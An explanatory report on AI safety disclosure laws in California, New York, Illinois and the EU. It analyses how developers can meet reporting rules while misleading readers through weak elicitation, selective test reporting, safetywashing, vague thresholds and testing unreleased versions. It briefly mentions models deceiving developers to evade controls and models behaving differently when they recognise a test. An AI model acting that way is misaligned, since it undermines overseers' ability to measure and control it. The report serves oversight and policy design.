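# Designing AI safety disclosures that resist strategic compliance

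## What must AI developers disclose about safety, and what is compliance in form only?

In AI safety disclosures, companies that build the most capable AI models tell the public or a government what severe harms those models could help cause and what the companies are doing about them. Such harms include help with making a biological weapon, cyberattacks that run without human direction, and a model escaping its developer's control. Several leading companies began publishing these disclosures voluntarily. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of its 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), but judged the reporting too uneven across companies and made it compulsory. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own, more detailed rules.

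An AI safety disclosure rule leaves much of the important work to the developer it regulates, which picks the tests, runs them, decides what result would count as dangerous and writes up the outcome. The developer can do everything the wording requires and still leave readers with a poor idea of the risk. Designing a rule that makes this difficult or expensive starts with what the present rules require.

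### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and managing severe risks from its models. SB 53 lists ten topics that the plan must cover, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include the level of ability the developer treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must follow its plan, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The developer must also review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

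A safety report accompanies the release of a particular model. State laws call it a transparency report, and companies usually call it a model card or system card. In California, every frontier developer, meaning one that trains models using computation above a threshold set by law, must publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Only the largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These requirements apply when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party, so a model that a company keeps for its own engineers needs no safety report.

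Large developers send the state a separate, nonpublic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house, normally every three months. California lets a developer switch to another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing, while New York requires the regulator's agreement.

Governments learn from incident reports that something has already gone wrong. The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. One listed event requires no injury: a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The European rules are broader. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a five-day deadline for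 reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying-out of weights, whether or not anyone is harmed. Its deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### Evaluation, elicitation and thresholds

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to judge its risks. It may be a set of virology questions, a simulated computer network for the model to break into, or an experiment that compares people working with and without the model's help.

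The score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking task with a bare prompt and a single attempt may complete it once it has a terminal for running code, better instructions and twenty attempts. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and it can include further training. Samwald and colleagues define it by its purpose of measuring the full range of abilities that "can likely be attained". A score from weak elicitation is best read as a lower bound, because the model may be able to do much more.

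A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The state laws require large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, but don't set any themselves. The European Code goes somewhat further. Developers still choose where to set their risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. Developers must also add a safety margin in case testing did not elicit the model's full capabilities.

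### The four regimes in December 2026

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the laws.

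The legal duty comes from the EU's AI Act, and the Code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets that duty, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing is not a complete defence, because under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The figures for computation and fines in the last column of the table come from the AI Act.

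| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500m revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What is published | Safety framework (large developers); safety report with each new or substantially modified model | Same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; audit report, redacted | Summaries of the framework and safety report, only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
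| What goes only to the state | Incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if there is imminent danger to life); summaries of internal-use risk | Incident reports within 72 hours (24 hours if imminent danger); summaries of internal-use risk | As in New York | Full framework and full safety report; incident reports, first version within 2 to 15 days |
| What may be redacted | Trade secrets, and matter affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties; the developer must describe and justify each cut and keep the original for five years | Same | Same | In public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; in the regulator's copy of the safety report, only what national security law requires |
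| Who checks | No auditor; Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | No auditor; an office in the Department of Financial Services reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | Independent auditor every year from 2028; state emergency agency and Attorney General review incident reports; Attorney General can sue | The EU's AI Office; also outside evaluators, unless the developer justifies doing without |
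| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | As in New York | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026; older models August 2, 2027 |
| Text | AGORA | the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* | the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* | Samwald and colleagues |

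Only the Californian and European duties are in force so far. The European duties have been enforceable for four months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the first year as a grace period before the Commission could demand information or recall a model. Illinois's duties take effect in stages, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the state's yearly audit requirement as the first in the United States. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. Latham & Watkins reads that as a commitment the company defines for itself, which seems right.

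The American and European designs differ most in who sees the test results. Under the Code, the AI Office receives a nearly unredacted safety report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, while the public may get a short summary or, for some models, nothing. Under SB 53, the public summary is the main document. The state also receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, but no fuller account of the tests on a released model. The company keeps the unredacted originals. The public will learn little from the confidential filings. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the state will publish yearly summaries of incidents from 2027, but in anonymized form.

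The state fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. For a developer just over the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though a company can commit more than one violation. The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that omits its safety report breaks the law but cannot be fined under them.

Earlier bills in California and New York were stricter than the final laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, that are missing from the law he signed a year later. They include yearly outside audits, requirements to disclose testing, and fines of up to 10% of computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. New York's bill carried fines of up to $10 million and $30 million when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul,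 who objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026 as aligning it with California's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists a 100-person threshold for catastrophe and a $100 million minimum for computing costs in New York, but neither is in the amended text. New York's regulator may still consider further reporting and publication requirements without a new statute.

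### Strategic compliance

Strategic compliance means meeting the wording of a disclosure rule while withholding or distorting the information that lawmakers meant the rule to produce.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to strengthen safeguards once a model can complete 20 of 40 practice break-ins on simulated networks. The testers give the model a written description of each network and one attempt, with no tools for running code. It completes 11. In its safety report, the company gives the score, notes that it is below the threshold and concludes that the existing safeguards are enough. With a terminal and ten attempts at each break-in, which a real attacker would have, the same model would have completed 27. The reported score is accurate, but if the company chose the limited set-up because it expected a low score, this is strategic compliance.

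Open non-compliance would be visible to outsiders because the company would release the model without publishing a report. Fraud would require a false statement, such as reporting the 11 as the best result after running the test with tools and seeing the 27, or saying that the model had tools when it had none. In either case of fraud, a log would contradict the report.

Honest error is much harder to distinguish from strategic compliance. The testers may have sincerely believed that tools would make no difference, or a software fault may have disabled the terminal without anyone noticing. The published report could then be identical to the strategic one. Only the reason for the set-up differs, and outsiders cannot see it because it is in people's heads or in internal messages. This is a good argument for rules that require developers to disclose the test set-up, since a reader who knows that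 the model had no tools can discount the score without having to determine anyone's motives.

The legal line between strategic compliance and fraud is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Some strategic compliance is probably already illegal but very hard to prove. All three state laws prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, so a literally accurate report of 11 out of 40 might still be unlawful. But the laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company that tested without tools would presumably argue that its method was normal. An attorney general would first have to learn that a better test was available.

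The regime determines how much of the trick would be discovered. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results but does not mention tools or numbers of attempts. A developer under the Code must tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official reading those samples would have a fair chance of noticing that the model never had a terminal. Members of the public would see only a high-level summary and probably would not notice.

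### Why look at finance and pollution?

The record of compulsory AI disclosure is short. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and outsiders seldom have their own measurements to compare with a developer's. Disclosure has been compulsory for much longer in two other fields. Listed companies in the United States have had to file annual reports since the 1930s, and American factories have reported their toxic releases to a public register since the late 1980s. As in AI, the firm does much of the measuring, writes the report and benefits from a favourable number.

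These fields are useful because other evidence sometimes shows whether a report was accurate. A company may have to restate its accounts years later. An air monitor outside a factory fence records the pollution that drifts over it, whatever the factory has reported. A researcher with both the report and an independent measurement can calculate the gap between them and check whether it shrinks when auditing or inspection rules change. Many studies lack such a measurement and have to infer manipulation from odd patterns in the reported figures, which is weaker evidence.

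## Why does a duty to disclose not by itself produce the truth?

Economists have asked whether disclosure laws are needed at all. Around 1980, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal everything about their products without such a law, bad news included. Economists call this result unravelling. The conditions are more useful than the conclusion to anyone writing a reporting rule, because each one that fails gives a firm a different way to keep its readers uninformed.

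### Unravelling

Suppose three AI developers each want to license a model to a large bank, which cares how well the model resists misuse. If the bank could tell the models apart, it would pay $90 million for the strong one, $40 million for the middling one and $20 million for the weak one. It knows there is one of each, but not which firm has which. Each firm knows its own model's quality and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet, but it cannot lie.

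If all three keep quiet, the bank can only offer the average, which is $50 million. The strong firm does better by proving its quality and collecting $90 million. The bank then knows that a quiet firm is either middling or weak, so it offers the average of those two, $30 million. The middling firm can get $40 million by proving its quality, so it does. The weak firm then gets $20 million whether it speaks or not.

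*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that buyers' inferences can lead even a single seller with no competitors to reveal quality. In its example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples and may print any true statement on the label. If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". More generally, the seller announces a set of possible qualities that must include the true one, and buyers pay for the lowest quality in the set, so announcing a wider set than the truth can never raise the price. Buyers need no experience with the seller to reason this way, because they only have to consider what a seller with a better product would have said.

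Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any piece of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by showing everything.

If this held for AI, a developer that published nothing about its model's ability to help with biological weapons would in effect be admitting to a bad result, and lawmakers could simply ban lying. Grossman concluded that there is no case for a disclosure law when disclosure is free, but he told readers to treat that conclusion with extreme caution because it fails once disclosure has a cost.

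### When unravelling fails

Verrecchia's survey of the theory, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), restates his 1983 result that when publishing costs firms money, for instance because competitors can use the information, only firms with good enough news publish. If proving quality costs each of the three developers $25 million, the strong firm still publishes and keeps $65 million. The middling firm doesn't publish, because it would keep only $15 million, less than the $20 million the bank would pay for the weak firm's model. The bank then offers $30 million to either firm that hasn't published, so the weak firm gets $10 million more than its model is worth.

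Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and price equals quality. Let d be the cost of disclosure and t the cut-off below which firms stay quiet. A firm exactly at the cut-off gets t − d by publishing and t/2, the average quality of the quiet firms, by saying nothing. These are equal when t = 2d, so a cost of 10 keeps every firm below 20 quiet. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) cites a later result of Verrecchia's that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. Disclosure has a real downside for AI developers too, since details of a biology test could help an attacker, but a firm with a poor result can easily use that risk as an excuse.

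Unravelling also fails when readers cannot tell whether the firm has any information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's earnings, and this uncertainty has become a standard answer. With the same range of qualities and no cost of disclosure, if one firm in four does not know its own quality, every informed firm below about 33 keeps quiet. Half of the quiet firms are ignorant of their quality, which averages 50, and half are hiding a quality that averages just under 17. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay about 33, which is more than any of the hiding firms could get by telling the truth.

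AI evaluations seem to fit this case closely. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran, so a missing result may mean that the test went badly or that nobody ran it. A duty to publish every result may also give the developer a reason not to run some tests. Verrecchia mentions a 1985 analysis by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite of how a duty to report results affects a firm's incentive to gather them.

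Disclosure also depends on readers being sceptical about what is left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose a private fact or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of safety reports get very little such feedback, because someone who overestimates a model's safety may never find out.

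A second experiment is closer to a compulsory regime, because it removed the option of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, required senders to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time and mostly benefited, because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The tactic worked even though receivers understood that senders were using complexity to hide bad news. The journal version of *Complex Disclosure* suggests that receivers were naive about the tactic or overconfident about their ability to read through it. Officials who read safety reports for a living should do better than players in a laboratory, but it is hard to guess how much better.

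The last condition is that someone can check the claim. Grossman's example is a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can test this, because "best" has no definite meaning. A developer's statement that its safeguards are "robust" has the same problem. Where quality is hard to describe, Grossman proposes a warranty against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. But an AI developer's warranty against catastrophe would reassure nobody, because the event is too rare to reveal much about the product and the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

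Even precise claims can leave readers uninformed or misled. Milgrom points out that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also shows that when the buyer can absorb only some of the data, the salesman presents the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. If a developer runs 40 evaluations and its report has room for only five, a careful reader who knows about the 40 is not misled but can't tell whether the other 35 results were slightly worse or terrible. A reader who thinks there were only five evaluations is badly misled.

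### What a legal duty adds

A duty to publish deals directly with the cost problem, because middling and weak firms must report even when they would rather not. It can also deal with ignorance, whether honest or convenient, if the law requires firms to run the tests as well as publish the results. It does much less to stop readers from misjudging a complicated report or firms from making claims that nobody can check, and a firm that complies strategically relies on both.

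A badly drafted duty can make things worse. Grossman's example is American securities law, which requires a company issuing new stock to disclose every material fact. If something goes wrong, buyers can sue and search the company's records for a fact it left out, so the company discloses an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, until readers can no longer tell a good firm from a bad one. Narrower rules may do better. Fishman and Hagerty, in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990), analysed a party who can prove some but not all of what it knows. They found that limiting its freedom to choose what to show sometimes makes the disclosure more informative.

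All of the unravelling arguments also assume that firms do not lie. As Verrecchia notes, economists usually justify this assumption by pointing to the lawsuits and ruined careers that lying can bring. The theory therefore already relies on penalties to keep firms truthful, and those penalties must be large enough to deter lying.

### The deterrence condition

A misleading report pays when

**B > pF + c**

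B is what the company gains if readers believe the report. For an AI developer, this might be an earlier launch or the money it saves by not building stronger safeguards. The chance that someone detects the deception is p, and F is the company's total loss if that happens, including fines, damages and lost customers. The cost of making the report misleading is c. It is almost nothing if the company only has to run a weak test, but it could be large if the company has to make a model look safe to an outside tester who may arrive on any day.

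Suppose a company would gain $50 million from a violation, and its only loss would be a $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation. Even if detection were certain (p = 1), the company would come out $49 million ahead, so adding inspectors would not deter it. The fine deters only if the company also expects to lose about $49 million in other ways.

Other losses might deter a misleading report. Suppose exposure would cost the company $300 million in total, mostly in cancelled contracts, the chance of detection is 10%, and misleading the reader costs $5 million. The expected cost of misleading is then 0.1 × 300 + 5, or $35 million, which is still less than the company gains from it. The table starts from these figures and changes one term at a time.

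| Kind of design feature | Main term | Invented change | Gain against expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that tighten in small steps, so that no single result decides a launch | B | Gain falls from $50m to $30m | $30m against $35m: no longer pays |
| Independent audits, backchecks (second measurements that test the auditor), protection for whistleblowers, access for outside researchers | p | Detection rises from 10% to 20% | $50m against $65m: no longer pays |
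| Larger fines, personal liability for the executive who signs, publicity that costs customers | F | Loss rises from $300m to $500m | $50m against $55m: no longer pays |
| Fixed test procedures, surprise tests, continuous monitoring | c | Cost of misleading rises from $5m to $25m | $50m against $55m: no longer pays |

Because p multiplies F, each has little effect when the other is small. With a 1% chance of detection, and c still at $5 million, the loss would have to reach $4.5 billion to cancel a $50 million gain. Many features affect more than one term. Publishing a report raises p because more people can look for faults in it, and raises F because exposure becomes more embarrassing. But a favourable public report also attracts customers, so B may rise too. A precise capability threshold makes a breach easier to prove, but it can make the whole value of a launch depend on one number. When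 the company chooses and pays its own auditor, p may be lower than it appears.

B also depends on how readers interpret missing details, as in the unravelling argument. If customers and officials assumed the worst about every omission, a vague report would gain the company nothing, and the law would hardly need a fine.

Raising c, the cost of hiding or falsifying information, may have a further advantage when several parties report to the same reader. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that, under some conditions, when hiding or falsifying information is costly, each party reveals more if the others do. When honest disclosure is costly instead, each party reveals less if the others reveal more, and an extra source can leave the reader worse off. A regulator who adds outside testers would therefore be wise to keep the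 cost of honest reporting low.

The condition is a simplification. It treats a 10% chance of losing $500 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $50 million, but a real board may fear the first much more. It also treats the company as one person, but the manager who picks the test may get a bonus for an early launch and leave before anyone discovers the problem. That manager's B and F then matter more than the company's. Honest mistakes involve no such calculation, so larger penalties will do little to prevent them except by making people more careful.

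### Measured and unmeasured work

A rule that makes misleading reports unprofitable can still make AI models less safe, for a reason Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991. They analysed an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same hours, paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to offer a large bonus for the tasks that are easy to measure.

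A developer's safety team might have 1,000 hours before a release. It spends 500 on a virology test that the law requires and an auditor checks, and 500 looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. If the regulator doubles the penalty for errors in the virology result, the team may move 300 hours from this search to the test. The published result becomes more accurate and the report contains no deception, but the team has only 200 hours left to look for unknown dangers.

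Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests some remedies. The regulator can find a way to measure the neglected work, even roughly, or weaken the incentives for the work that is easy to measure. It can also require the developer to assign the two kinds of work to different people, so that time spent working on the virology score does not reduce the time spent searching for everything else.

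## How can a safety report meet the rule and still mislead its reader?

The developer that tested its model without tools and truthfully reported 11 break-ins out of 40 used one of several methods that can mislead readers. A developer can also run many tests and publish the most convenient result, set a limit that no result could clearly breach, or put bad news where few people will look. Each method produces a report in which every statement is accurate, and a developer can do any of these things without intending to mislead. Most of the evidence therefore concerns reports that misled their readers, or could have, and very little of it shows that anyone intended this.

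### Choosing among tests and runs

Suppose a developer must strengthen its safeguards if a model scores 48 or more on a hacking test. Its staff could run the test in five equally defensible ways, with different instructions, time limits and samples of tasks. The model's true score is 50, and each set-up measures it with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 4 points. If the staff run all five and report only the lowest score, that score averages about 45, because the lowest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean (50 − 1.16 × 4 = 45.4). The reported score falls below 48 about 84% of the time, compared with 31% if the developer commits to one set-up in advance.

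The reader sees one score and a description of a sound method. To detect the selection, the reader would need to know how many set-ups the developer ran, and preferably all five scores. Innocent selection is very common, because people try several versions of a test while they build it and discard the faulty ones. They probably look harder for faults in a set-up that gave an unwelcome score, so they can end up selecting favorable scores without intending to mislead. The calculation is also something of a worst case. If all five set-ups share the same tasks, their errors are correlated, and choosing the best score inflates the result less.

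The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking on which companies want a high score. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model at once and published a score only for the version they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the first three months of 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period.

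The researchers then tried the tactic themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different late versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their simulation of the gain is also hard to rely on, because they estimate about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

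Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of noise. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's early replies skipped the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and publish only the best. Arena's stronger argument is that it keeps collecting votes, so a lucky score soon moves closer to the model's true score. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. When a developer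 runs a safety test only once, before launch, there are no new data to correct a lucky low score, so it stays in the report.

A developer has even more room to mislead when it can choose among entirely different tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, cites a study that compared 12 models on four such tests and found low agreement between the tests. A developer that ran all four could probably find a flattering result to report.

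OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a small example of how disclosing the number of tests run helps readers. OpenAI reported a 90% success rate on CVE-Bench, a public test of a model's ability to break into web applications, but ran only 34 of the 40 challenges, which it attributed to technical problems. A reader can work out that the rate on all 40 would have been between 77%, if the model had failed the other six, and 92%, if it had passed them.

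### Safety scores that measure ability

A developer can also choose a test that people call a safety test but that mostly measures the model's capability. Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for misleadingly presenting a project as more helpful to AI alignment than it is. A research paper also titled *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the word a narrower, measurable meaning: passing off improvements in general ability as progress in safety.

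Ren and colleagues combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one ability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests that best separates the models. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability score, where 100% means an identical order. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

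| Test | What it covers | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that people would rate highly | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Social bias when the question contains the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when it does not | −37.3% |
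| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score just from training a larger model, and announce that its model had become more truthful. The choice of which results to report also matters within a single test. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind presented results from the disambiguated half of BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's creators included that half only for contrast.

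A reader could discount such a claim if the developer also gave the test's correlation with ability, or the score of an equally capable model that had not received the safety training. The developer may sincerely believe the claim and may sometimes be right, since a more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes. The correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold. A test that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, but a rising score on it is poor evidence that safety work caused the rise.

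### Weak elicitation

If a model completes a break-in on 20% of single attempts, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer can truthfully report either figure, and the choice may determine whether the model crosses a capability threshold.

The better number depends on the danger. An attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can keep trying, so 89% is closer to the real risk. Someone following laboratory instructions may need weeks to learn that the instructions were wrong, so the single-attempt figure is more relevant in that case. The 89% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the model always completes 8 tasks out of 40 and never completes the other 32, its score is 20% whether it gets one attempt at each task or ten. Readers need the results for each task, or at least the scores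 for both one attempt and several.

Outsiders have occasionally seen how large the effect is in practice. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which Zach Stein-Perlman published in June 2025, collects several cases:

- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72.
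- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, had obtained 0.51 from the same model on those tasks.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Meta concluded from its tests that its model was not dangerous. Stein-Perlman doesn't think it was dangerous either, but he argues that the tests could not have ruled the danger out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same bias in most risk evaluations, which tend to underestimate the worst case.

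It is hard to tell whether weak elicitation is strategic or results from a shortage of time or money. Testers may have only a week before launch, and some models recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI disclosed that an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, had declined or only partly answered 30% of the questions on one biology test, which explained an apparent dip in its score. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it doesn't mistake refusal for inability.

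In the same report, OpenAI used different numbers of attempts for different tests and explained why. For competition-style hacking challenges, it measured whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, it used the success rate on single attempts because it wanted to know how consistently the model could exploit fairly simple weaknesses. A sceptical reader can disagree with that choice only because OpenAI stated it.

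Repeated attempts matter just as much for safeguards, but in the opposite direction. If a model resists 99% of independent attacks, it has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts, and the model passes at a given number only if it gave no unsafe help in any of those attempts.

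### Thresholds and safeguards too vague to fail

A developer can report a high score and still conclude that its model is below the threshold if nobody knows which score would have been above it. The reader sees a table of results and a reassuring verdict, but not what result would have changed that verdict. Ideally, the developer would write this down before running the test.

AI Lab Watch found this gap at all three companies it examined in its 2025 review. OpenAI wrote that its o3 model was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its ceiling. The company did not explain why these results meant the model could not yet meaningfully help novices, or what results would have shown that it could.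 Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the difficult stages of making a weapon, but did not say what level of help would count as consistent. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

Without telling readers, Anthropic also changed how it used one set of biology questions. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that the questions had become too easy to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it neither repeated nor withdrew this warning.

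Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reached a similar result more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the chemical and biological tests in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a published reporting checklist called STREAM. Two of the researchers normally assessed each test separately, all three settled disagreements together, and they invited the companies to object. None of the reports said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities. The researchers had picked these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average report was probably worse.

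Promises about safeguards can be just as loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment to share summaries of certain findings with the public "where feasible". A company that shares nothing has not clearly broken this promise. Smaller developers often publish only vague statements. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Almost all of them (99.6%) had a model card and 75.2% had fields about safety, but the safety text was often a general disclaimer that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it.

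Vague thresholds are defensible, because nobody knows exactly what score on a set of virology questions corresponds to a real increase in danger, and a specific number might give a false impression of precision. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex report defines "High" hacking ability partly as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which leaves plenty of room for argument. The wording of OpenAI's framework was later central to a dispute over this model's safeguards. But OpenAI tied the definition to three tests and treated the model as High once it had passed the threshold on all three, even though the company was not certain that the model had the ability. For one of the biology tests, OpenAI also published an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

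A published threshold doesn't prevent a developer from explaining a bad result away. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of Mythos trained without refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and measured persuasion of simulated people. Those reasons are reasonable, but they were presumably true before the test, and readers would trust them more if Anthropic had listed them then.

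### Testing a different version

Suppose a developer tests a version of its model for hacking ability on March 1, and it scores 44, below the threshold of 48. The developer then trains the model further on programming, which raises the score to 52, and releases it on April 1 with a report that gives the March score of 44. Every statement about the test is true, but the report omits exactly which version the developer tested and what it changed afterwards. A short delay between testing and release is hard to avoid, because thorough testing takes time and developers keep fixing faults until release, so the report should also explain why the company believes the later changes did not matter.

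Companies' reports vary on whether the final round of safety tests used the released version, so Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes this as a point of comparison. Singh and colleagues noted a similar problem outside safety testing, where the version of a model ranked on Chatbot Arena was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

A developer should test the released product to learn whether its safeguards work, but should test the model without safeguards to learn what dangerous knowledge it has, since an attacker may remove or evade the safeguards. A report can mislead readers by presenting a low score from a model trained to refuse the questions as a measure of the model's dangerous knowledge.

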